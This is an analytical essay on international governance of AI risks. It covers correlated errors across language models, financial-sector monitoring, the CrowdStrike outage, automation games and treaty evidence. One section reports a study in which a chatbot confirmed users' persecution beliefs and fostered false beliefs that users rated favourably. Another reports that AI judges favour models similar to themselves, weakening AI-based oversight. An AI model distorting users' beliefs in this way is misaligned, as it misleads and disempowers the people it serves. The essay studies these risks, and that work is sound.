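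The 60 per cent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two models each failed independently in 5 per cent of cases, both would fail in 0.25 per cent of cases, and they would give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those. For the ten banks, the important figure is how often the failures coincide. Random guessing is also a low standard of comparison, since exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer that people choose too. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to the truth.

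Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes account of both how often mistakes coincide and whether they are the same. They call it CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree, weighted by the probability that each assigns to each answer, and $c_{exp}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 81 per cent of the time and would share a wrong answer about 0.3 per cent of the time, so their expected agreement would be 81.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of the questions,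 their score is about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unclear. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were again multiple-choice, whereas banks and ministries mostly use models to write text or take actions.

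*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a later test: when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models, an obvious safeguard, was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote failed when too many of the others chose the same wrong option.

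Shared mistakes among AI models could also weaken verification. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states might one day let an AI system they both trust examine their models, so that no human inspector sees the secrets. Goel and colleagues tested a simpler version of this, in which nine models marked other models' written answers without a list of correct answers. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41. An AI inspector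 that makes the same mistakes as the model it examines could pass a model that a different inspector would fail.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect job seekers. They used real CVs and job descriptions and assumed that each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is unjust. But New York City's law on auditing hiring algorithms, which Kim and colleagues mention, requires companies to audit their own tools, and an audit of one tool cannot show that all 20 firms turned down the same person.

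The simulation also gives some reason to be cautious about requiring diversity. In a version where each firm had one vacancy, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms did best with the newest models because each was more accurate, even though these models shared more errors than a random selection did. A treaty that obliged banks or hospitals to use different models might make a joint failure less likely but ordinary decisions worse, so negotiators would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

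### What financial supervisors count

Financial regulators have made some progress towards the register that the ten banks would need. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) sets out indicators that national authorities could collect. The Board coordinates financial regulators internationally, and its decisions are not legally binding. It prepared the report at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency and based it partly on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

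Some indicators measure how much financial firms use AI, such as the share of firms using it for each kind of work and how far they let it decide without human review. Others measure dependence on suppliers. Authorities could keep registers of critical AI services, count how many rely on a single provider or on closely connected ones, and assess how easily a firm could replace each service. To track the risk that many firms will buy or sell at once, the Board suggests counting how many firms use each popular model or source of training data. Supervisors could then see whether banks rely on the same model or on different ones.

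Britain has some of the best public data on dependence on AI suppliers. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three largest suppliers of AI models made up 18 per cent of the suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44 per cent in 2024. Outside companies implemented 17 per cent of AI uses in the first survey and 33 per cent in the second, but firms rated only about 16 per cent of these outsourced uses as highly material to their business. On these figures, dependence on a few suppliers was growing fast, but mostly in work that a bank could do without for a while. The data are now two years old and come from firms' own assessments.

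The indicators can only suggest where a joint failure might happen. The Financial Stability Board says that direct measures, such as stress tests or records of how AI models interact in a market, are "not currently available". Few authorities collect data on AI-driven market correlations, and the Board notes that there is still little evidence that such correlations affect market outcomes. One approach is to study what happens when a popular system stops working. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume and price swings changed during ChatGPT outages. That suggests many traders were relying on ChatGPT, but it does not show whether this leads them to make the same mistakes.

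Record-keeping is another weakness. Some firms that buy a model and adapt it list the result as their own, while others list it as a third party's. If five of the ten banks listed it as their own, a register would show five independent models where there was only one. Banks can also download some models and run them without a contract, or buy a service from a company that depends on a larger supplier. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none collected it more often, which is slow for a market where firms can switch models in weeks.

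In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board moved from monitoring to advice with *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation addressed to the financial sector. A summary by the law firm Orrick (2026) lists 12 practices, including managing concentration in the supply chain and planning how to continue business if a supplier fails. Each firm can follow these recommendations by itself, but a good plan to switch to a second supplier might still fail if all of the first supplier's other customers have chosen the same one.

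States could therefore measure much of the risk of correlated failure with data that supervisors have begun to collect. The largest gap in these data is how similar models from different suppliers are. To fill it, supervisors could test every bank's model on the same set of simulated shocks and compare which models fail on each shock. Supervisors already get a result for each model when they test banks separately, so the extra work is mainly in using common tests and comparing the results. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend that the organisations behind public rankings routinely track correlations, since the data already exist.

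Verification would also be fairly straightforward. A government could promise to keep a register of the AI suppliers behind its critical services and to tell other governments how many of those services use each model. Because a few companies supply customers in many countries, other governments could compare these totals with the suppliers' own records. Suppliers and banks would want to keep customer lists confidential, but the comparison requires only the totals. Agreement would be harder outside finance, since hospitals and power companies have no equivalent of the Financial Stability Board to set common definitions.

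### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The best numbers on disempowerment concern individual users. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential because they can seldom tell from a transcript what users actually value or what they did afterwards.

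To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. A smaller Claude model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work. A larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe, and a further step grouped similar cases into summaries. In the severe cases, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or wrote messages to romantic partners that users sent word for word.

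Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations and was the most common of the three severe forms. The researchers calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them. This is probably an underestimate, since someone who later regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

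The decimals make the ratings look more certain than they are. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one step of the human ones, but this is a lenient test on a four-step scale. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one step on all but the severe ones. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant cases. The researchers say that the results are not precise estimates and that rates will differ for other companies' chatbots.

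The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, including within the most affected subjects, but the researchers could not identify a cause. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

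Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that many did not notice. Ratings were much lower where the transcript showed, often through expressions of regret, that users had acted against their values. A government that relied on satisfaction surveys to detect a loss of influence could easily miss it.

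These figures can't be used to measure gradual disempowerment. The researchers looked at conversations one at a time and did not follow any person or institution over months. The sample contained no business software, and the first filter would probably have discarded a ministry's automated claims system as technical work. More fundamentally, a person can lose influence without being disempowered in the study's sense. In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a clerk can understand that a machine has taken over his work, disapprove and say so, and still have no influence over what happens next.

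The method lets researchers study a large number of private conversations without reading them, and the team published its prompts and rating scales so that other companies could repeat the work. But the data belong to the companies, so a foreign government could not check a reported figure of 0.076 per cent unless the company or its home state gave it access.

### Indicators of people's influence over institutions

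A measure of gradual disempowerment would have to cover offices, firms and public finances rather than conversations. States could start with indicators that follow from Kulveit and colleagues' argument, such as the share of public revenue from wage taxes, which finance ministries generally know. But that share also changes when the oil price rises, the population ages or parliament reforms the tax system. It could also stay steady even if officials followed software recommendations in every decision.

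Governments could also test whether an office can work without AI. Suppose an office settled 1,000 claims a week before it adopted a model. Once a year it switches the model off for a week, and in the latest test its staff settle 250. The result shows how much capacity the office has lost, and observers from other states could attend the test. The result would be harder to interpret if the office had sensibly moved staff to other duties, and it would not show who was really making decisions during the other 51 weeks.

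To check whether officials examine a model's recommendations, an authority could slip fictitious files into the ordinary caseload, each with a recommendation that a careful official should reject. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into the scans of ordinary bags. Officials who reject 90 of 100 bad recommendations are evidently examining the files, while those who reject ten are mostly signing what the model gives them. Unlike a count of overruled decisions, this test can show whether officials rarely overrule the model because they are inattentive or because its recommendations are good. It works only while experts can still recognise a bad recommendation, and it doesn't cover the larger decisions about what the office is for.

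Combining these indicators into an index would raise the same value questions that make disempowerment hard to define. In one country, officials might remain attentive while more of the government's revenue came from AI companies, and in another the reverse might happen. Comparing how much influence each country's people had lost would require weighting the indicators. A scientific panel could recommend weights and explain them, but governments would probably choose different ones.

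For gradual disempowerment, states can check compliance with some promises, such as publishing assessments or holding the yearly switch-off test, but they can't yet measure whether keeping those promises preserves people's influence. They don't need to wait for an index before collecting the separate indicators, and participants in Athens had good reason to worry that a demand for quantified evidence could postpone action indefinitely. Any later promise to keep human influence at a certain level would also need a starting figure, as promises to cut sulphur emissions did. States would need to collect that data early, because an office can't measure how carefully its clerks read files after it has replaced them.

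## Whether other states have a stake in a domestic problem

A government that records how carefully its clerks read files has little reason to share the results with other states unless it wants something in return. Whether it does depends on how much those states' choices affect it. In the following example, which uses invented payoffs, two states each decide whether to keep humans in key roles or automate those roles.

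| | B keeps humans | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A automates | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by automating whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps humans, and 1 instead of 0 if B automates. B faces the same choice, so both automate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state can get the better outcome alone, so both have a reason to want an agreement and a way to check that the other keeps it.

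Now suppose that restraint gives a state a payoff of 3 and automation gives it 2, whatever the other state does. Each state will keep humans in key roles out of self-interest, so neither needs a treaty. A state that automates anyway hurts only itself, so in this case sceptics are right to call the matter domestic.

The rivalry can also be weaker. Suppose a state that automates alone gets 2 instead of 4, and the rest of the table stays the same. Each state now does better by making the same choice as the other, so it gains by holding back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. An agreement would mainly have to reassure both sides, which is easier than stopping two governments that each gain by cheating.

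Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar argument about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task. They present the race as a prisoner's dilemma with almost the same numbers, but reject that picture. They argue that racing increases the risk of war and of losing control of the technology, even for the winner, and that the winner might not end up dominating anyone. Racing might make sense if the rival were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival's choice. They also expect a race to increase the risk of gradual disempowerment. But their argument is about who builds the most powerful AI first, and a country could stay out of that race and still let a model it bought abroad run its tax office.

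### Armies, exporters and benefits offices

Kulveit and colleagues claim in *Gradual disempowerment* that countries relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might fall behind countries that give more power to AI. If so, states that want to preserve human influence face a prisoner's dilemma. The paper cites earlier writing on AI and strategy to support this claim, but gives no examples of states that have fallen behind. The argument is also much stronger for some activities than for others.

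The argument that other states have a stake is strongest for defence. An army that waits for an officer to approve each shot could lose to one that doesn't, and a country can't accept losing a war as it might accept a slightly lower income.

Exporters also face foreign competition. If a translation agency has to use human translators and charges five times as much as a foreign rival that uses AI, it will probably lose most of its customers, and its government will lose tax revenue. But a country doesn't have to match its competitors in every industry. Many rich countries use subsidies and tariffs to protect farms that foreign producers could undersell. Countries have also differed for decades in their working hours and the size of their public sectors.

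Whether a country that falls behind economically can still choose to limit automation depends on the size of the gap. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the one that keeps humans in key roles grows by 2 per cent a year. If the automated economy grows by 3 per cent, it will be about 22 per cent larger after 20 years, a gap its neighbour can tolerate. If it grows by 10 per cent, it will be about four and a half times as large and could spend that many times as much on weapons. Growth of 10 per cent a year from automation is still a forecast, so the evidence doesn't yet show that a country would lose its independence by limiting automation.

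The claim is weak for most public administration, because a benefits office in Portugal doesn't lose claimants to one in South Korea. Kulveit and colleagues give two other reasons why governments would automate: AI can be faster and cheaper than officials, and a system that stays under control doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or refuse instructions on principle. Both reasons would appeal even to a government with no foreign rivals. Such a government might value automation at 3 and restraint at 2 whatever other states did, so a treaty that removed foreign competition would not change its choice. The cause would be domestic, as sceptics say, even if the harm to citizens was serious.

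Products carry culture across borders. If people in a small country get much of their news and advice from a chatbot built abroad, the company's design choices affect what they read and perhaps what they value. Their parliament can regulate the chatbot, but the company may leave a small market rather than redesign its product. The country therefore has a stake in the rules that the company's home state makes. It also has a reason to bargain jointly with other small countries, which could make a worldwide treaty unnecessary.

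Competition between states has sometimes been good for ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Charles Tilly's work on how European states developed, argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers to keep up with their rivals. If AI does the work and the fighting, the same rivalry gives governments less reason to look after their people. This part of the argument requires only that people become less useful to competing governments, not that automated states grow spectacularly.

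Some states have a stake in how others automate, mainly in military forces and in industries where a large lead would turn into military power. Automating a permit office or a school has too little effect on military power to justify a treaty on competitive grounds.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Correlated failure can harm other countries even if no state is racing another, because customers in many countries share suppliers. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon uses machine learning to detect attacks, but an ordinary software error caused the outage that followed. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the program expected 20 input fields and the update contained 21. The mismatch made the program read memory outside its assigned area, which crashed the computers. Four updates to the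 same feature in March and April had worked as expected, so months of normal use had not revealed the fault.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, at 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. About 99 per cent of the affected software was not back online until 29 July. The disruption was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. A supervisor who looked only at the share of computers running CrowdStrike's Falcon software would have badly underestimated the danger, which is a good reason to build registers of suppliers around critical services.

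Insurers estimated that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. These included all the airlines on the list and about three quarters of the leading banks and healthcare companies, as Axios reported in *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). A photograph in Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024) shows screens at Gatwick Airport in Britain warning passengers of possible delays.

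Researchers could observe some of the damage without help from CrowdStrike or its customers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to look for hospital services that had gone offline and found disruptions in nearly 1,100 services at 759 American hospitals. More than half of these services were not clinical or were impossible to classify, so the count doesn't show how many patients received worse care. But a government could use similar measurements to watch for failures in other countries.

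The insurance company Parametrix (2024) estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It put losses at $1.94 billion in healthcare and $1.15 billion in banking, and the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives its figure for air travel as $0.86 billion. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover at most 10 to 20 per cent of the total, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, another firm that models cyber risk, estimated insured losses at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reported. These were early estimates, and the $5.4 billion figure leaves out companies based abroad, so it can't be used to calculate what the outage cost other countries.

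Other governments had a clear interest in how CrowdStrike tested its updates but no direct authority over the testing. Suppose better testing costs a supplier's home country 10 and prevents losses of 6 there and 20 abroad. The home government has no reason to require the testing, because its country would lose 4, even though all countries together would gain 16. Other states could change its decision by offering something in return, such as equally strict tests for their own suppliers.

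If the testing prevented losses of 12 at home, the home government would have reason to require it without any agreement. The heavy American losses in 2024 suggest that domestic losses will sometimes be large enough to give a government that reason. CrowdStrike also had its own reasons to act. Within weeks it had improved its tests, begun releasing updates in stages and given customers more control over when to install them. It hired two outside firms to review its software and its release process. A foreign government that wanted to confirm these steps would still depend on what the company or American regulators chose to tell it.

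An AI supplier with customers in 30 countries could spread a fault in the same way. Recovery might be quicker if the model ran on the supplier's own servers, because the supplier could restore the old version in one place, whereas Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing machines by hand. But people would probably take longer to notice the fault. A computer crash is obvious at once, while a medical model that starts to underrate a symptom still gives fluent answers. Hospitals in different countries might each see a few odd cases and not suspect a fault until they compared records. This gives governments a practical reason to tell one another about failures, even if they agree on nothing else about AI.

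### Governments that gain from automation

The payoff examples treat each state as a single player, but governments sign treaties, and a government may gain when its citizens lose. Soldiers can check a government's power by refusing to fire on a crowd, and officials can do so by refusing to carry out an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove these checks by replacing both soldiers and officials, and that better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grow.

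They also warn about taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, which seems an obvious remedy for lost wages. The payments might keep people comfortable but give the government more power over them, because they would depend on it for money and it would no longer need their taxes.

Suppose the people of two countries receive a payoff of 3 if both countries keep humans in key roles and 1 if both automate, while their governments receive 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. The people of both countries would want an agreement to keep humans in these roles, but neither government would have a reason to propose one. The governments might prefer a different treaty, in which each promised not to criticise how the other automated its police. Sceptics usually argue that international agreements should have modest ambitions because these risks are domestic, but a government that wanted to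 automate without outside constraints could make the same argument.

Not every government would gain in this way. Elected leaders still need votes, and a legislature that expects to lose influence can press for an agreement or refuse to ratify a bad one. Even rulers who don't answer to voters have something to lose. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until the important decisions no longer depend on them either. A dictator who replaces unreliable generals with software also comes to depend on whoever maintains it, possibly a company in another country.

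These fears could lead to an agreement that protects only rulers. For example, governments might promise that a head of state will always be able to switch off military AI. That could prevent a disaster, but it would not help a citizen challenge a police decision. To protect the public, an agreement would need to require measures that people can use themselves, such as published reports and a right of appeal, because their government may not complain on their behalf.

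Other countries have a security interest in whether governments still need their people. A government that needs soldiers has to persuade enough of them that a war is worth fighting. If it can fight with machines, its neighbours lose some of that protection. This follows from Kulveit and colleagues' account of how soldiers restrain governments, though they don't make the point about neighbours themselves. It makes the automation of armies hard to dismiss as a domestic matter. The governments most likely to threaten their neighbours may also be the least willing to accept limits, which is a familiar problem in arms control.

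### Cooperation when nobody knows the danger point

Even governments that sincerely wanted to protect human influence would not know how much automation was too much. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty in experiments on climate change, based on a theory from Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. According to the theory, if countries know where a catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, the threat of catastrophe enforces the agreement, because a country that fails to do its share brings the catastrophe on itself.

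*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how uncertainty about a catastrophe affects cooperation between players. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure of the threshold at which the catastrophe would begin, but uncertainty about its severity made no difference.

Two later papers show why, using experiments in which students at the University of Magdeburg played for real money in anonymous groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. The chips represented emissions cuts, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. In most versions of the game, every player lost €15 if the group bought too few chips. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, neither of which was binding, and then all chose at the same time how many to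 buy.

If the group knows that it needs 150 chips, each player can buy 15 for €6. Once nine players have done so, the tenth gains by doing the same, because spending €6 saves her €15. Suppose instead that the group knows only that the required number is between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more €1 chip reduces the risk of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer on average, plus the 5 cents she receives for every chip bought. A selfish player won't buy it, although the group would do best to buy all 200.

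Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared these two games with a third that had the €0.05 payments but no catastrophe. One hundred students played each version. Groups that knew the danger point bought 151 chips on average, and eight out of ten avoided the loss. Groups that knew only the range bought 77. Nine of them were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had reduced its risk by 7 per cent. Groups with no catastrophe to avoid bought 49 chips, about half of the 100 that would have been best for them. Only 33 per cent of those players bought as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 98 per cent of players who knew the danger point.

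The theory also predicts how much uncertainty players can tolerate. An extra €1 chip is worth buying only if the range is no wider than

$$\frac{X}{c_B - b} = \frac{15}{1 - 0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips}$$

where $X$ is the loss in euros, $c_B$ the price of an expensive chip and $b$ the payment each player gets for it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

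| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups certain to avoid it | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups with a range of 145 to 155 still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by only five chips on each side eliminated success. The two 2014 papers report identical results for the games they share, so they probably use some of the same sessions and shouldn't count as separate confirmations. But other researchers, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), report a similar pattern in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. Every group succeeded when it knew the danger point, and uncertainty generally made things worse.

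Whether governments cooperate once warning signs appear may depend on how precise the warnings are. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of warnings on cooperation with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended up too small, players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Nine out of ten groups that knew they needed $120 raised it, compared with three out of ten that knew only that the amount lay between $0 and $240. Other groups received a warning in the sixth round that narrowed this range. Four out of ten reached $120 when the warning narrowed it to between $84 and $156, and seven out of ten when it narrowed it to between $108 and $132.

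A precise warning seemed to help even when it came halfway through the game, although with ten groups per version, the difference between seven and three could easily be chance. Only two of the groups with the precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe. A warning about gradual disempowerment would have to be far more precise than any that researchers can now offer, and come while people still had the influence to act on it.

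Gradual disempowerment looks most like the games with no threshold or an uncertain one. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes critical thresholds but no values for them, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that becomes irreversible at some unspecified point. The experiments suggest that a credible warning of such a point would make governments do somewhat more, but not nearly enough. Groups that received such a warning bought 77 chips instead of 49. Even if a treaty's drafters can work around the vagueness, governments are less likely to make sacrifices to stay within a limit that nobody can locate.

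Correlated failure is more promising. In the ten-bank example, a crisis begins when five banks fail together, so supervisors know that the danger rises sharply when a fifth bank adopts the same model. A real banking system has no such exact threshold, but stress tests could narrow the range, and each regulator could see how the risk would change if one more bank adopted the model.

Cooperation was harder in the laboratory games than in diplomacy in one important respect. The students played the final game once, anonymously, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge, whereas states meet year after year and can retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year if the other state automates in response. The threat of retaliation works only if the other state notices the cheating. Retaliation is also hard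 to reverse, because a government that has dismissed its experienced officials can't easily go back to restraint.

In other ways the games were easier than the problem governments face. All the players agreed that losing €15 was bad, each stood to lose the same amount, and everyone learned exactly what the others had contributed. Governments don't agree that disempowerment is a loss, and some may expect to gain from it. The number of chips players contributed doesn't predict what states will do, but cooperation failed for a reason that also applies outside the laboratory. Each player paid the full cost of an extra chip and got back only a small part of the benefit.

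Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that an agreement needs its own penalties when the danger point is too uncertain to deter anyone, and they cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. States could similarly address correlated failure by refusing to buy AI for hospitals or banks from countries that don't enforce agreed testing rules. A penalty is harder to devise for a government that has automated its own welfare office, because the office sells nothing that other countries could refuse to buy.

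## What treaties against diffuse harms have achieved

Penalties seem to matter outside the laboratory too. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled the existing research on whether treaties work. Researchers have measured the effects of very few of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. A search of about 24,000 records found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

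Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help these less successful treaties, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, and that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better.

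On this evidence, security treaties did no better than environmental ones, which weakens the sceptics' case for limiting AI treaties to dangers that inspectors can check for. Those on the other side who want to start with reporting duties have to explain why transparency would achieve more for AI than it seems to have achieved elsewhere.

The averages also hide a lot. Child labour and sulphur emissions have no common unit, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

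$$Z = \frac{\text{estimated effect}}{\text{standard error}}$$

This measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation, not how large it is. A 2 per cent cut in emissions with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points scores 4, while a 20 per cent cut with a standard error of 10 percentage points scores 2. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. And governments may add oversight bodies mainly to treaties on hard problems, which would make the oversight look useless even if it helped.

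### Five regimes and their results

Individual cases show more about what makes an agreement work than the averages do. The five regimes below all deal with harm that builds up from many ordinary decisions.

| Regime | What the rules count | Who measures it | What governments promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, from 1979 | Tonnes of each pollutant | A joint monitoring programme | Best efforts, later fixed cuts | European sulphur emissions fell by 80% or more from their peak |
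| Ozone, from 1985 | Production and trade of listed chemicals | Governments, with expert panels | Cooperation, later binding phase-outs | Nearly 99% of the controlled chemicals are gone |
| Climate, from 1992 | Tonnes of greenhouse gases | Governments | A general aim, later national targets | Global emissions rose |
| Tobacco, from 2003 | Mostly domestic measures, such as advertising bans | Governments | To adopt the measures | A smaller share of people smoke |
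| Basel III, from 2010 | Banks' capital and liquid assets | Bank supervisors | Minimum standards that are not legally binding | Banks hold more capital |

The last column doesn't show what the agreements caused. Without treaties, sulphur emissions might still have fallen, and greenhouse gas emissions might have risen faster.

### Air pollution

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned that sulphur from other countries was acidifying Scandinavia's rain and lakes. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts that when a Swedish delegate raised this in an OECD committee, most members thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

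Eleven countries then tracked how sulphur moved across Western Europe. Their "blame matrices" estimated how much of the pollution in each country came from each of the others. For example, a government might learn that its own chimneys produced 30 of every 100 tonnes of sulphur that fell on its territory, and that one neighbour's produced 50. In 1977 the project concluded that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in each country. The measurements showed that a problem most governments had considered domestic crossed borders. A register of the foreign AI suppliers that a country's hospitals depend on could have a similar effect on governments that now regard correlated failure as domestic.

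The 1979 convention required its members only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". A 1984 protocol shared the cost of monitoring. The first numerical limit came in 1985, when some members promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from their 1980 level by 1993. From 1988, negotiators based new limits on critical loads, which are estimates of how much pollution an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm. Each country mapped its own critical loads, and a computer model calculated the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection across Europe. Critical loads therefore gave governments something like the known danger point that helped students cooperate in the threshold experiments.

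Part of the fall in sulphur emissions had causes other than the treaties. Several Eastern European countries signed the 1985 protocol, but Grennfelt and colleagues note that substantial cuts there began only after the region's industry collapsed around 1990. *A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China* attributes the long decline in Europe and the United States to slower economic growth as well as to policy.

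Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, tried to isolate the treaties' effect with synthetic controls. For each country that joined a protocol, she built a weighted average of several countries that did not, choosing the weights so that its emissions followed the same path as the member's before the protocol. The average's later emissions estimate what the member would have emitted without the protocol. If a member's emissions fell from 100 to 60 while its synthetic control's fell from 100 to 80, the method attributes 20 points of the fall to the protocol and the rest to other causes. She excluded Germany, Poland, the former Soviet republics and other countries that the collapse of communism had transformed.

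Sulphur emissions were 23 per cent lower than in the synthetic controls after five years and 22 per cent lower after ten. The protocol on nitrogen oxides, which mostly come from engines and power stations, reduced emissions by an estimated 11 per cent after five years and 18 per cent after ten. For volatile organic compounds, such as solvent fumes, the estimated reductions were 15 and 20 per cent.

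The sulphur result depends heavily on the starting date. Isaksen counts from 1980, and the whole gap had opened by about 1985, when governments signed the protocol. When she counts from 1987, the year it came into force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant. She thinks governments cut early because the 1979 convention already aimed at sulphur and a 1980 baseline rewarded early cuts. But she acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to ratify.

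Poirier and Hoffman report that the effects of treaties appear larger when measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force, and they suggest that negotiating may itself change governments' behaviour. This more general finding is subject to the same uncertainty, because governments may also sign treaties that require what they have already decided to do.

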